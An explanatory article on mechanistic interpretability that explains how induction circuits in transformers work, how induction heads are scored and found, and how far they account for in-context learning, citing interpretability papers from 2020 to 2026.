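# Induction circuits and mechanistic interpretability: from finding circuits to intervening on them

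## Transformers as networks of connected parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which internal parts of a neural network compute a given behaviour, and how. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and an automatic training process sets its constants, called weights. Engineers choose the layout and the training process, but nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows. Researchers have to recover it afterwards, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The first well-understood result of this kind in language models was the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that together continue a pattern that has already appeared once in the text.

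Most other ways of studying a model do not examine its internals. A benchmark measures how often its answers are right, and a saliency map marks the pixels or words to which a prediction is most sensitive, but neither explains the steps between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls an analysis mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals and intervenes on them to support causal claims. These conditions matter because two models can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently, one by a rule that holds generally and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

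*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution methods, which were developed to explain why a model made a particular decision, from mechanistic work, which studies how a model solves a whole class of problems. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some practical goal, so a plausible story about the inside of a model is not enough.

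### Origins in vision models

This line of research began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, neuron by neuron, and made three claims that they labelled speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks, and that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

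The evidence for the first two was detailed. Some neurons responded to curves at one particular angle. The researchers checked this with artificial images. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it closely mimicked the learned one. A car detector combined wheels at the bottom of its window with car windows at the top. A circuit for dog heads kept separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, each inhibiting the other, and merged them only at the end. The evidence for universality, which the researchers called anecdotal, was that a couple of simple features appeared in several networks. They also reported a difficulty the field still faces, which is that a single neuron need not stand for a single thing. One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

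Six years later, some of the claims have held up better than others. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that features are directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others. They find support for the idea that similar computations recur across models, but much weaker support for the idea that models come to share the same internal representations.

Intervention served as a test of understanding from the start of circuits research. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights.

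Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, including Olah, applied the approach to language models a year later. They studied toy models with at most two layers, while GPT-3 had 96, and left out one of the two standard kinds of block because they had made little headway in understanding it. They found induction heads in these toy models. They also had to rethink how the parts of a network connect, because a language model's layers pass information along differently from InceptionV1's.

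### From text to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces cut by a fixed procedure. A token is often a word together with the space before it, but it can also be a fragment or a punctuation mark. A vocabulary may hold around 50,000 tokens. The same word can be split differently depending on what comes before it. Elhage and colleagues note that " Ralph" with its leading space is one token, but after an opening quotation mark the name splits into "R" and "alph". In its main phase of training, the model is trained only to predict the next token from those before it.

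At every position in the text, the model outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total, so that raising one token's logit raises its probability at the expense of all the others. The loss at that position is then

loss = −log p(actual next token | all tokens up to here)

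with the natural logarithm. If the model gave the actual token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69. If it gave one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over a very large body of text. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale: it is e raised to the average loss, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a draw from 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers who study circuits use logits and loss as measuring instruments. They change something inside the model and see how far the numbers move.

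### The residual stream, attention heads and MLP blocks

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is standard in circuit research, the embedding consists of 768 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A part of the model reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of its own, and writes to the stream by adding a vector to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits.

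Each layer has two blocks. The first contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions. A head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position, and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. Each position's score is the dot product of its key with the query, which measures how well the two match. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. A head "attends to" a token when that token's weight is large. The head also computes a value vector at each position, averages the values using the weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that one calculation determines where the head takes information from and a separate one determines what it carries over. To represent word order, GPT-2 adds a position vector to the embedding.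 Newer models typically apply position to the queries and keys inside the attention heads instead, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

The second block, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to produce a much longer vector, whose entries are called neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry (for instance, setting negative values to zero) and uses another matrix to return the result to the width of the stream. Each attention head and each MLP block is called a component. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components.

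### Why the model can be drawn as a graph

Every component adds its output to the stream and leaves in place what was there before. The stream at any depth is therefore a sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. Suppose that a late head reads through a matrix R, and that the stream holds the embedding e, the output a of an early head and the output m of an MLP block. Then

R(e + a + m) = Re + Ra + Rm

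The late head's input is a sum of terms, one for each earlier component that wrote to the residual stream, however many layers lie between them. If the late head reads with a matrix R, and the early head's output is a = Wz, where W is its output matrix and z is some vector, then the early head's term is Ra = (RW)z. The product RW acts like a direct connection between the two heads, although the model doesn't store it. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. The circuits in *Zoom In* had edges only between adjacent layers, but in a transformer an edge can run from any component to any component in a later layer, and from a layer's attention heads to its own MLP block.

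*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 15 edges in a small transformer with two layers. The first attention block reads only the embedding, the first MLP block reads the embedding and the attention output, and each later block reads one more input, until the final output reads the embedding and the outputs of all four blocks (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, of which 28,512 run from head to head. Each pair of heads in different layers has three edges, because the later head can use the earlier one's output in its queries, its keys or its values. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every token position its own copy of the nodes, which increases the graph for one set of short test sentences to roughly 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 26 million in Meta's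 Llama-3-8B (2024).

Most of these edges carry little information. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every head-to-head edge in GPT-2 small by how well the directions one head writes line up with those the other reads. Only 1,051 edges stood out from comparable pairs. The median distance between linked heads was five layers, compared with four among all possible pairs, so long-range links are common. The scores come from the weights alone, so they measure what the model could transmit, which may differ from what it transmits on a given text.

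A path through the graph is often easier to understand than a layer. The shortest path runs straight from the embedding to the logits. It involves only the current token, so it can contribute only a tendency for one token to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Although each component reads a sum of terms, the effects of those terms need not add up, because the softmax inside a head or the nonlinear function inside an MLP block mixes them. The model also rescales the stream before each component reads it, a step called layer normalisation, and the scaling factor depends on everything in the stream. The terms separate cleanly only if the analyst holds that factor fixed.

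Some recent designs change the stream. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design in which each layer takes a weighted average of earlier outputs instead of a plain sum. The weights differ from token to token, so the strength of an edge depends on the text. The large model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version of this design. Other designs run several streams in parallel. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

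### Circuits, interventions and handles

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and the connections between them, proposed as the cause of a given behaviour. It is a hypothesis until someone tests it. Researchers usually want the subset to be small. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call it a sparse subgraph, and the open models they studied had between 234 and 1,188 components. Even the 156 components of GPT-2 small allow about 10^47 different subsets, so nobody can find a circuit by trying them all. The parts can also be smaller than components, such as single neurons or learned features.

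Describing a circuit means stating which parts produce a behaviour and what each contributes, while intervening means changing something so that the behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues organise their survey around this distinction, comparing locating to diagnosis and steering to treatment, and complain that earlier reviews often blurred it. The two overlap because researchers change parts of a model to find and test circuits. But breaking a behaviour to learn where it comes from has a different aim from changing a model to improve it.

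People can intervene on a model in three ways. They can change its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, but the effect lasts only while they keep doing so. They can edit its weights, which alters the model for every later input. Or they can change its training, through the data or the objective, so that a different circuit forms.

A handle is an internal part that someone can change to alter a chosen behaviour predictably and with few side effects. For example, in a model that repeats passwords from earlier in a conversation, a head would be a good handle if removing it stopped this but left grammar, arithmetic and ordinary quotation intact. If removing it also ruined ordinary quotation, it would be a poor handle, even though it would still belong to the circuit for repeating passwords and the description of that circuit would still be correct.

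Correct descriptions therefore do not guarantee control, which Barez and colleagues count among the field's main limitations. They argue that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests may not give reliable control, partly because other components can compensate when one is changed. Another obstacle is that different tasks can share parts. For circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, Li and Subramani found that removing one task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as its own. Control also does not require a circuit, since some researchers steer models by adding a vector to the activations without a full account of the mechanism.

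## How an induction circuit works

When a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again, an induction circuit makes the model more likely to predict B next. The rule applies to any A and B, even if they never occurred together in the training data, so a stored table of common pairs cannot explain it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces the name to inductive reasoning, in which one expects whatever followed A before to follow it again. To apply the rule, a model has to find the earlier A, move forward one position and copy the token there, which two attention heads in different layers can do together.

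### Where a head looks and what it copies

Write x_i for the residual stream at position i, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for a head's query, key, value and output matrices. For the current position i and any position j up to i,

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_k exp(score(i, k))

output(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) (W_O W_V) x_j

where both sums run over the positions up to i. In practice models also divide the scores by a constant, which makes no difference here.

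The query and key matrices affect the head's output only through their product W_Qᵀ W_K, which determines where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this product the query-key circuit. The product W_O W_V determines what the head copies from there, and they call it the output-value circuit. Both circuits lie inside a single head, so they are much smaller than the induction circuit they contribute to.

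In the first layer the stream holds little besides token embeddings, so an analyst can combine these products with the embedding and unembedding matrices to get two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table gives the attention score for each pair of current and earlier tokens. The other shows how attending to a token changes every token's logit. With 50,000 tokens each table has 2.5 billion entries, but the largest ones are often easy to interpret. The separation between looking and copying is also exact. If researchers run a model that has no MLP blocks, save its attention weights and hold them fixed on a second run, the logits become a linear function of the tokens (leaving layer normalisation aside).

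A head copies if attending to a token raises that same token's logit. Elhage and colleagues tested for copying using the eigenvalues of the output-value table, where a positive eigenvalue roughly means that a group of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copied. They warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof.

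### Why one layer is not enough

Copying alone does not produce induction. Each head in a one-layer model can only implement what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token make some next token more likely. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head might make "mind" more likely. Where the head attends depends on the earlier and current tokens, and its effect on the output depends on the earlier and next tokens, but neither depends on all three. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The copying heads in these models attend to earlier tokens that tend to follow the current one in general, and they cannot pick out the token that followed it in this particular text.

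A first-layer head that ignores position gives the same output at the final A of the sequences A B C A and A C B A, although the first should continue with B and the second with C. The head finds the same tokens in both sequences, with the same keys and values. Nothing at B's position in the first sequence records that A came just before it.

Position information can separate the two orders, but this does not scale to long inputs. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define the task as outputting, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They prove that a one-layer transformer with h heads, width m and p bits of numerical precision can do this on inputs of length n only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number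 of heads, a fixed width and precision that grows with the logarithm of n.

The proof uses the model to solve a communication problem. Alice holds a list of k bits, Bob holds a number i, and Bob must name the i-th bit after a single message from Alice. They interleave their data into one sequence, with a question mark before the i-th bit, a zero before every other bit, and another question mark at the end. A model that does induction then outputs the i-th bit. Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average, so Alice can summarise her list's contribution to each head in a message whose length is proportional to mp. To guarantee that Bob can answer for every list, Alice must send at least k bits, so the summaries for all the heads must together hold at least that many. The bound holds whatever the model computes from the heads' outputs, so adding an MLP block after the attention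 does not help. The bound does not rule out a large one-layer model that does induction on short texts.

### Composition

A head in the second layer can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values. Demidov and Goswami (2024) call these three uses query, key and value composition in their teaching page *Induction*. Value composition chains two movements of information, so the pair acts like one head with its own attention pattern. Query and key composition change where the later head attends.

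Induction in its simplest form uses key composition. Suppose an early head always attends one position back, and let P be its output-value matrix. If e_j is the embedding of the token at position j, the stream there becomes e_j + P e_(j−1). The later head's score then includes the term

e_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K P) e_(j−1)

which compares the current token with the token before position j. If the matrix in brackets gives a large value when the two tokens are the same and a small one otherwise, the later head attends to any position whose predecessor matches the current token.

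Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the weights of a two-layer model. In all of the model's induction heads, both the matching term and the output-value circuit had strongly positive eigenvalues, as the account requires. Their first diagram showed these heads composing with only one earlier head, but they later found that a software bug had hidden other connections. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is therefore a minimal version, and even small models can learn a more elaborate one.

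### The sequence A B C A, step by step

Suppose a model has read A B C A and must predict the next token.

1. An early previous-token head attends one position back from each token. At position 2 it writes a mark that means "preceded by A". Positions 3 and 4 get the marks "preceded by B" and "preceded by C".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at position 4 from the current token, A. This query matches the key that carries "preceded by A", which is at position 2.
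3. The softmax puts most of the head's attention on position 2.
4. The output-value circuit copies the identity of the token at position 2, which is B, into the stream at position 4 and so raises B's logit.

The head uses the mark to determine where to attend, and it copies from B's own embedding. The match doesn't depend on which token B is, so the rule works for any B.

The head copies more cleanly when the matching score exceeds the others by more. If one position among four matches and its score is higher than each of the others by s, its share of the attention is e^s / (e^s + 3). An advantage of 8 gives about 0.999, and an advantage of 2 gives about 0.71. Suppose that full attention to a token would raise its logit by 5. With an advantage of 8, B gains almost all of that. With an advantage of 2, B gains about 3.6, C gains 0.5, and A, which occupies two positions, gains 1.0. The match's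 share also shrinks as the context gets longer. With one match among 1,000 positions, an advantage of 8 leaves about 0.75 of the attention on the match, and an advantage of 2 leaves less than 0.01.

An induction head's attention weights must add up to one even when it finds no match. Elhage and colleagues observed that the head then attends to the special token at the start of the text, whose value vector is small, so the head's output is small. Tokens that absorb attention in this way are often called sinks. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a 2023 open model, on passages from novels and found that about 60% of their attention fell on sinks.

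Some models can reach the same result by query composition. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that attends from the final A to the first A and copies the first A's position vector. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one to point to B. This requires position information that a head can copy from one token to another. The illustrated guide *Induction heads* explains that this information isn't provided in models that use position only to compute attention patterns, though these models could in theory rederive it.

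### Scores for induction heads

Elhage and colleagues first used "induction head" for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Olsson and colleagues, an overlapping team, conceded that this was vague and replaced it with a test on repeated random tokens. To pass, a head must attend to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Using random tokens rules out heads that succeed on ordinary text by attending to whatever usually follows the current token.

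The prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies, measured on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times after a start token. The copying score uses a head's output on 25 random tokens, converted directly into logits. Once the mean is subtracted and negative values are ignored, the score is the share of the remaining increase that goes to the attended token, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Both scores vary continuously, so researchers have to choose a cutoff between induction heads and other heads.

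It helps to keep four things apart:

- The behaviour is a fact about the model's output: B becomes more likely after A B … A.
- The head is the component that attends to B and copies it.
- The circuit is that head together with the earlier parts it depends on, above all a previous-token head.
- The score is a number from a test on artificial text.

The literature often uses one name for several of them. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), for example, specifies an induction head by its behaviour, as a function from strings to strings. But different circuits can produce the same behaviour, as GPT-2's alternative route shows. A high score on random repeats also doesn't mean that a head mostly does induction. In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, only 1.7% of the attention outside sinks went to the token after the last occurrence of the current one. By Oskin's criteria, 1,005 of the 1,024 heads were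 too diffuse for any single operation to describe them.

Researchers also disagree about whether a head must pass both parts of the test. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required both and found only seven induction heads among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) accepts that both properties should count in principle, but uses prefix matching as a proxy and selects the 50 highest-scoring heads, even if some of them score low.

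*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for using prefix matching alone, because nearly all heads contribute to copying and a copying score therefore distinguishes them poorly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It traced induction heads to the training examples that promote them, and a probe that measured only prefix matching performed worse than one that covered the whole head. These findings are compatible. If most heads copy, the copying score excludes few candidates, but a head that finds the right token and fails to copy it still lacks half of the mechanism.

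Prefix matching can also miss heads that have a related function. *HeadMem* (2026) examined heads that retrieve relevant material from a long text. In Llama and Mistral models, these heads tended to attend to the token after a match, as induction heads do, but in Qwen2.5 they attended to the matching token itself.

### Approximate matches and translation

The test uses exact repeats, but heads that pass it can do more on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues described three examples from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters:

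| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Olsson and colleagues gave the translation head the same sentence in English, French and German. At each word, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to what should come next, so its attention skipped forward or back where the word order differed. Its low copying score makes it a borderline case, but they still count it as an induction head. They suspect that later layers must process its output before it becomes a word in the new language.

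The test for the pattern-matching head used lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When predicting the number, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories. On a line with a month and an animal, for example, it attended mainly to earlier lines with a month and an animal, rather than to those with a colour and an animal.

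Both cases fit the scheme A* B* … A → B, where A* resembles A and B* resembles B. The mechanism could be the same as in the simple circuit, except that the query and key would match on meaning instead of token identity. Olsson and colleagues proposed this but could not trace it through the weights of a model with MLP blocks. Three selected heads show only that such cases exist. They also made the much larger claim that these heads drive most in-context learning, the improvement a model gains from material in its prompt.

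Oskin's data suggest that loose matching is common in prose. Oskin compared sixteen heads in Mistral-7B, which stood out for reading from earlier occurrences of the current token, with a simple rule that selects the occurrence with the longest run of identical preceding tokens. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads could supply a prediction, they were right and the rule was wrong, and in roughly four out of five of those, the occurrence they read from shared no preceding token with the current passage. That occurrence was typically in the same scene or about the same person. Oskin removed no heads, so the results show where the heads attend but not how much the model depends on them.

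### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Many words span several tokens. A Llama model, for example, splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time can reproduce these pieces in order, but it is hard to see how it could translate a word into another language when the translation has a different number of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that language models have a second set of heads for this, called concept induction heads.

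The researchers looked for heads that carry whole words by activation patching, which means replacing an internal value with its value from a run on another input. One prompt contained a string of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", then the same string followed by only the word's first token. A corrupted prompt had different tokens in the first half, so there was nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output from just before the word's first token in the second half of the repeated prompt, inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt, and measured the probability of the word's second token. A head that carried only the next token should not raise the probability of the one after it, so an increase suggests that the head carried the whole word. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the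 token immediately after the patched position.

The two rankings overlapped little in the four models tested, each with roughly seven or eight billion parameters. Token heads attended to the token they were about to copy, concept heads attended to the end of the coming word, and some heads did both.

Ablation experiments separated the roles of concept heads and token heads. Here, ablating a head means replacing its output with its average over ordinary text. Ablating the top concept heads in Llama-2-7b made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but didn't affect its ability to copy nonsense tokens. Ablating the top token heads destroyed that ability but didn't harm translation. Neither ablation hurt the model's ability to copy English words, which it can do with either type of head. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise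 have repeated word for word, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear, and the separation was weaker for words that are a single token.

The concept heads appear to represent meaning independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of about 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Function vector heads output a summary of the task shown in the examples. Patching these heads instead changed the output language but kept the word's meaning.

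In a follow-up paper, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used these heads to transform Llama-2-7b's internal vectors. After the concept-head transformation, analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing were correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The token-head transformation supported arithmetic on word forms, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

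The test on repeated random tokens therefore covers only one of the two routes. A random sequence contains no meaningful words, so it gives concept heads little to copy. A model can copy ordinary English by either route, so we can't tell which heads were responsible just by seeing it copy.

### Longer matches and smoothed counts

A single matching token is weak evidence about what comes next. Almost any noun could follow "the", so the word that came after the last "the" is a poor guess. A longer match narrows the choice. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for a circuit that matches any fixed number of preceding tokens.

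Large models favour longer matches. Oskin compared the attention that a position receives with the average for positions at the same distance. Across Mistral-7B's heads, positions received 1.71 times the average after a one-token match, 3.80 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. Attention rose by at least half as matches grew longer in 101 of the 107 heads with a strong preference for one-token matches.

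*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) explains what such a circuit computes. An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the last n − 1 tokens. Earlier theory treated induction heads as doing this using only exact matches. But long exact matches are rare, and counting alone gives zero probability to any continuation that has not yet appeared.

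In their two-layer construction, the first layer has k heads, which copy the tokens one, two and up to k places back. A second-layer head compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position j, and adds β to the score for every place where they agree. With equal weight on each place, the probability of token t is

P(t) = Σ_(j: token j is t) exp(β · matches at j) / Σ_j exp(β · matches at j)

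Every earlier position contributes, and its weight grows exponentially with the number of matching tokens. Take k = 2, and suppose that C appears once after a full match, D three times after a match on one of the two tokens, and E ten times after no match:

| β | P(C) | P(D) | P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.714 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

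At β = 0 the circuit predicts each token in proportion to how often it has occurred, regardless of context. As β grows it approaches hard copying, in which only the best matches count. Between these limits it mixes evidence from contexts of different lengths, which statisticians call smoothing. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a method from older language models, also averages the predictions from long and short contexts, but with preset weights. The circuit's weights depend on which matches the text contains, and a match counts even if the matching tokens are not adjacent. If no full match exists, the circuit uses shorter ones without needing a separate rule.

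The start token adds a second kind of smoothing. If the head always gives it some attention and its value contributes equally to every token, this adds a small constant to every token's count, so no probability is exactly zero.

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences of five symbols, in which each symbol depended on the previous two. When each pair of symbols had its own unrelated continuations, the trained models came close to the best possible predictor. They spread their attention over partial matches when there was no start token, and used the added constant when there was one. In a second task, where pairs that ended in the same symbol tended to have similar continuations, the models used partial matches even with a start token and gave more weight to matches on the latest symbol. A version of the construction with two trainable parameters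 did as well as the fully trained models.

Oskin reads the Mistral-7B figures as showing that the same exponential rule applies to a large model on real prose. The figures show more clearly that attention increases with match length than that the increase is exponential. Attention roughly doubles from one matching token to two but rises by only about a fifth for longer matches, and the head with the strongest preference for matches gives slightly less attention to matches of three or more tokens than to matches of two.

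## Whether induction circuits explain in-context learning

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. Whether that is right depends on what in-context learning means. Induction heads explain much of why a model predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones. In models with more than about a billion parameters, they matter much less for learning a task from a few examples.

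### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss at the 50th token of a text with its loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts:

token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The name and the order of subtraction come from Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which recommends giving this quantity its own name to avoid confusion. It is measured in nats, the unit of loss under the natural logarithm. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but the language and type of document are usually clear by token 50, and token 500 is close to the end of a 512-token sample.

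The other measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of new inputs that the model answers correctly when the prompt includes several worked examples of the task. This is the more common meaning of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues preferred the loss measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they conceded that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, divide few-shot tasks into extractive ones, whose answer is in the prompt, and abstractive ones, whose answer is not. A sentiment task is usually extractive, because the label "Positive" has already appeared in the examples. The prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" does not contain the answer, "Cairo", so a head that only copies tokens can't supply it.

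### The case made in 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, from one-layer models without MLP blocks to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, at many points during training. They offered six arguments and graded the combined evidence themselves:

| Claim | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
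| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Their argument from timing rests on an abrupt change early in training, which they called the phase change. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. None of this happened in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads. Predictions for individual tokens also changed as expected from induction. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, a model became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name recurred. It became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

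The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. But other abilities could also have formed during it. Apart from one comparison of datasets, all the models were trained on the same text in the same order.

To go beyond correlation, the researchers changed the architecture. They let each head blend every key with the one before it, which does the job of a previous-token head:

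new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is a number that the head learns, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. This change lets a single layer do induction. One-layer models now showed the rise in the token-loss difference, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. Induction is therefore enough to produce the rise. Larger models may also use other mechanisms, and Olsson and colleagues graded this evidence as weak for those models.

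Their strongest evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations, each removing one head from a small model at one point in training. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. The ablations held the attention patterns of later heads fixed, so they didn't measure how previous-token heads help induction heads find their targets. Removing most other kinds of head increased the token-loss difference. The researchers attribute this to damage to ordinary prediction, which left more room for the context to help. A model's token-loss difference can therefore rise because the model gets worse at predicting early tokens.

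"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its full-scale models, because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size. Its causal evidence therefore covers only models with up to six layers.

The remaining arguments were meant to bridge that gap. Olsson and colleagues pointed to the translation and pattern-matching heads, suggested that the same mechanism could match on meaning, and noted that the measurements looked alike in small and large models, which suggests a common cause. They graded the example heads as evidence of plausibility and the comparison across sizes as an analogy. They also gave a rival explanation, that large models have room for many other heads that build on earlier ones. If these also form during the phase change, together they could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

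One of their findings cast doubt on the loss measure. After the phase change, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same token-loss difference. The large model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its lead within the first ten tokens. Few-shot scores can even rise while the token-loss difference falls. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found this in three models of up to 3 billion parameters as they trained. The difference fell because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones.

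### What the circuit's formation waits for

Training changes weights in small steps, so it is not obvious why induction heads appear suddenly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this in two-layer models without MLP blocks. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then another example of one of the two characters, which the model had to label. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so memorising them did not help. The models first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, and accuracy stayed at 50% for a while. Then the loss dropped sharply, accuracy reached 99.99%, and induction heads appeared.

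Several parts that learn smoothly on their own can produce a long plateau and then a sudden drop in loss when they have to learn together. Suppose that training must find numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, with the loss ½(1 − abc)². The push on a is then (1 − abc)bc. If all three start at 0.1, the push is about 0.01, because changing a barely changes the product while b and c are small. If b and c are already 1, the push on a is 0.9.

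Singh and colleagues looked for such parts by clamping, which means that from the start of training they fixed some of the model's activations to the values a finished circuit would compute. The model then only has to learn the rest.

| Clamped from the start | How the loss then fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| The previous-token head's attention pattern | Much the same |
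| Everything the first layer contributes | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying by the induction head | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | Almost smoothly |
| The first layer and matching | Smoothly |

They concluded that the phase change happens only when three abilities have developed together: the first layer must pass each token's identity forward, and the induction head must match its query to the right key and copy what it finds to the output. Earlier researchers had concentrated on matching and treated copying as easy. But slow learning of either can delay the phase change, depending on the data. The models took longer to learn matching when the data had more kinds of character, and longer to learn copying when it had more labels.

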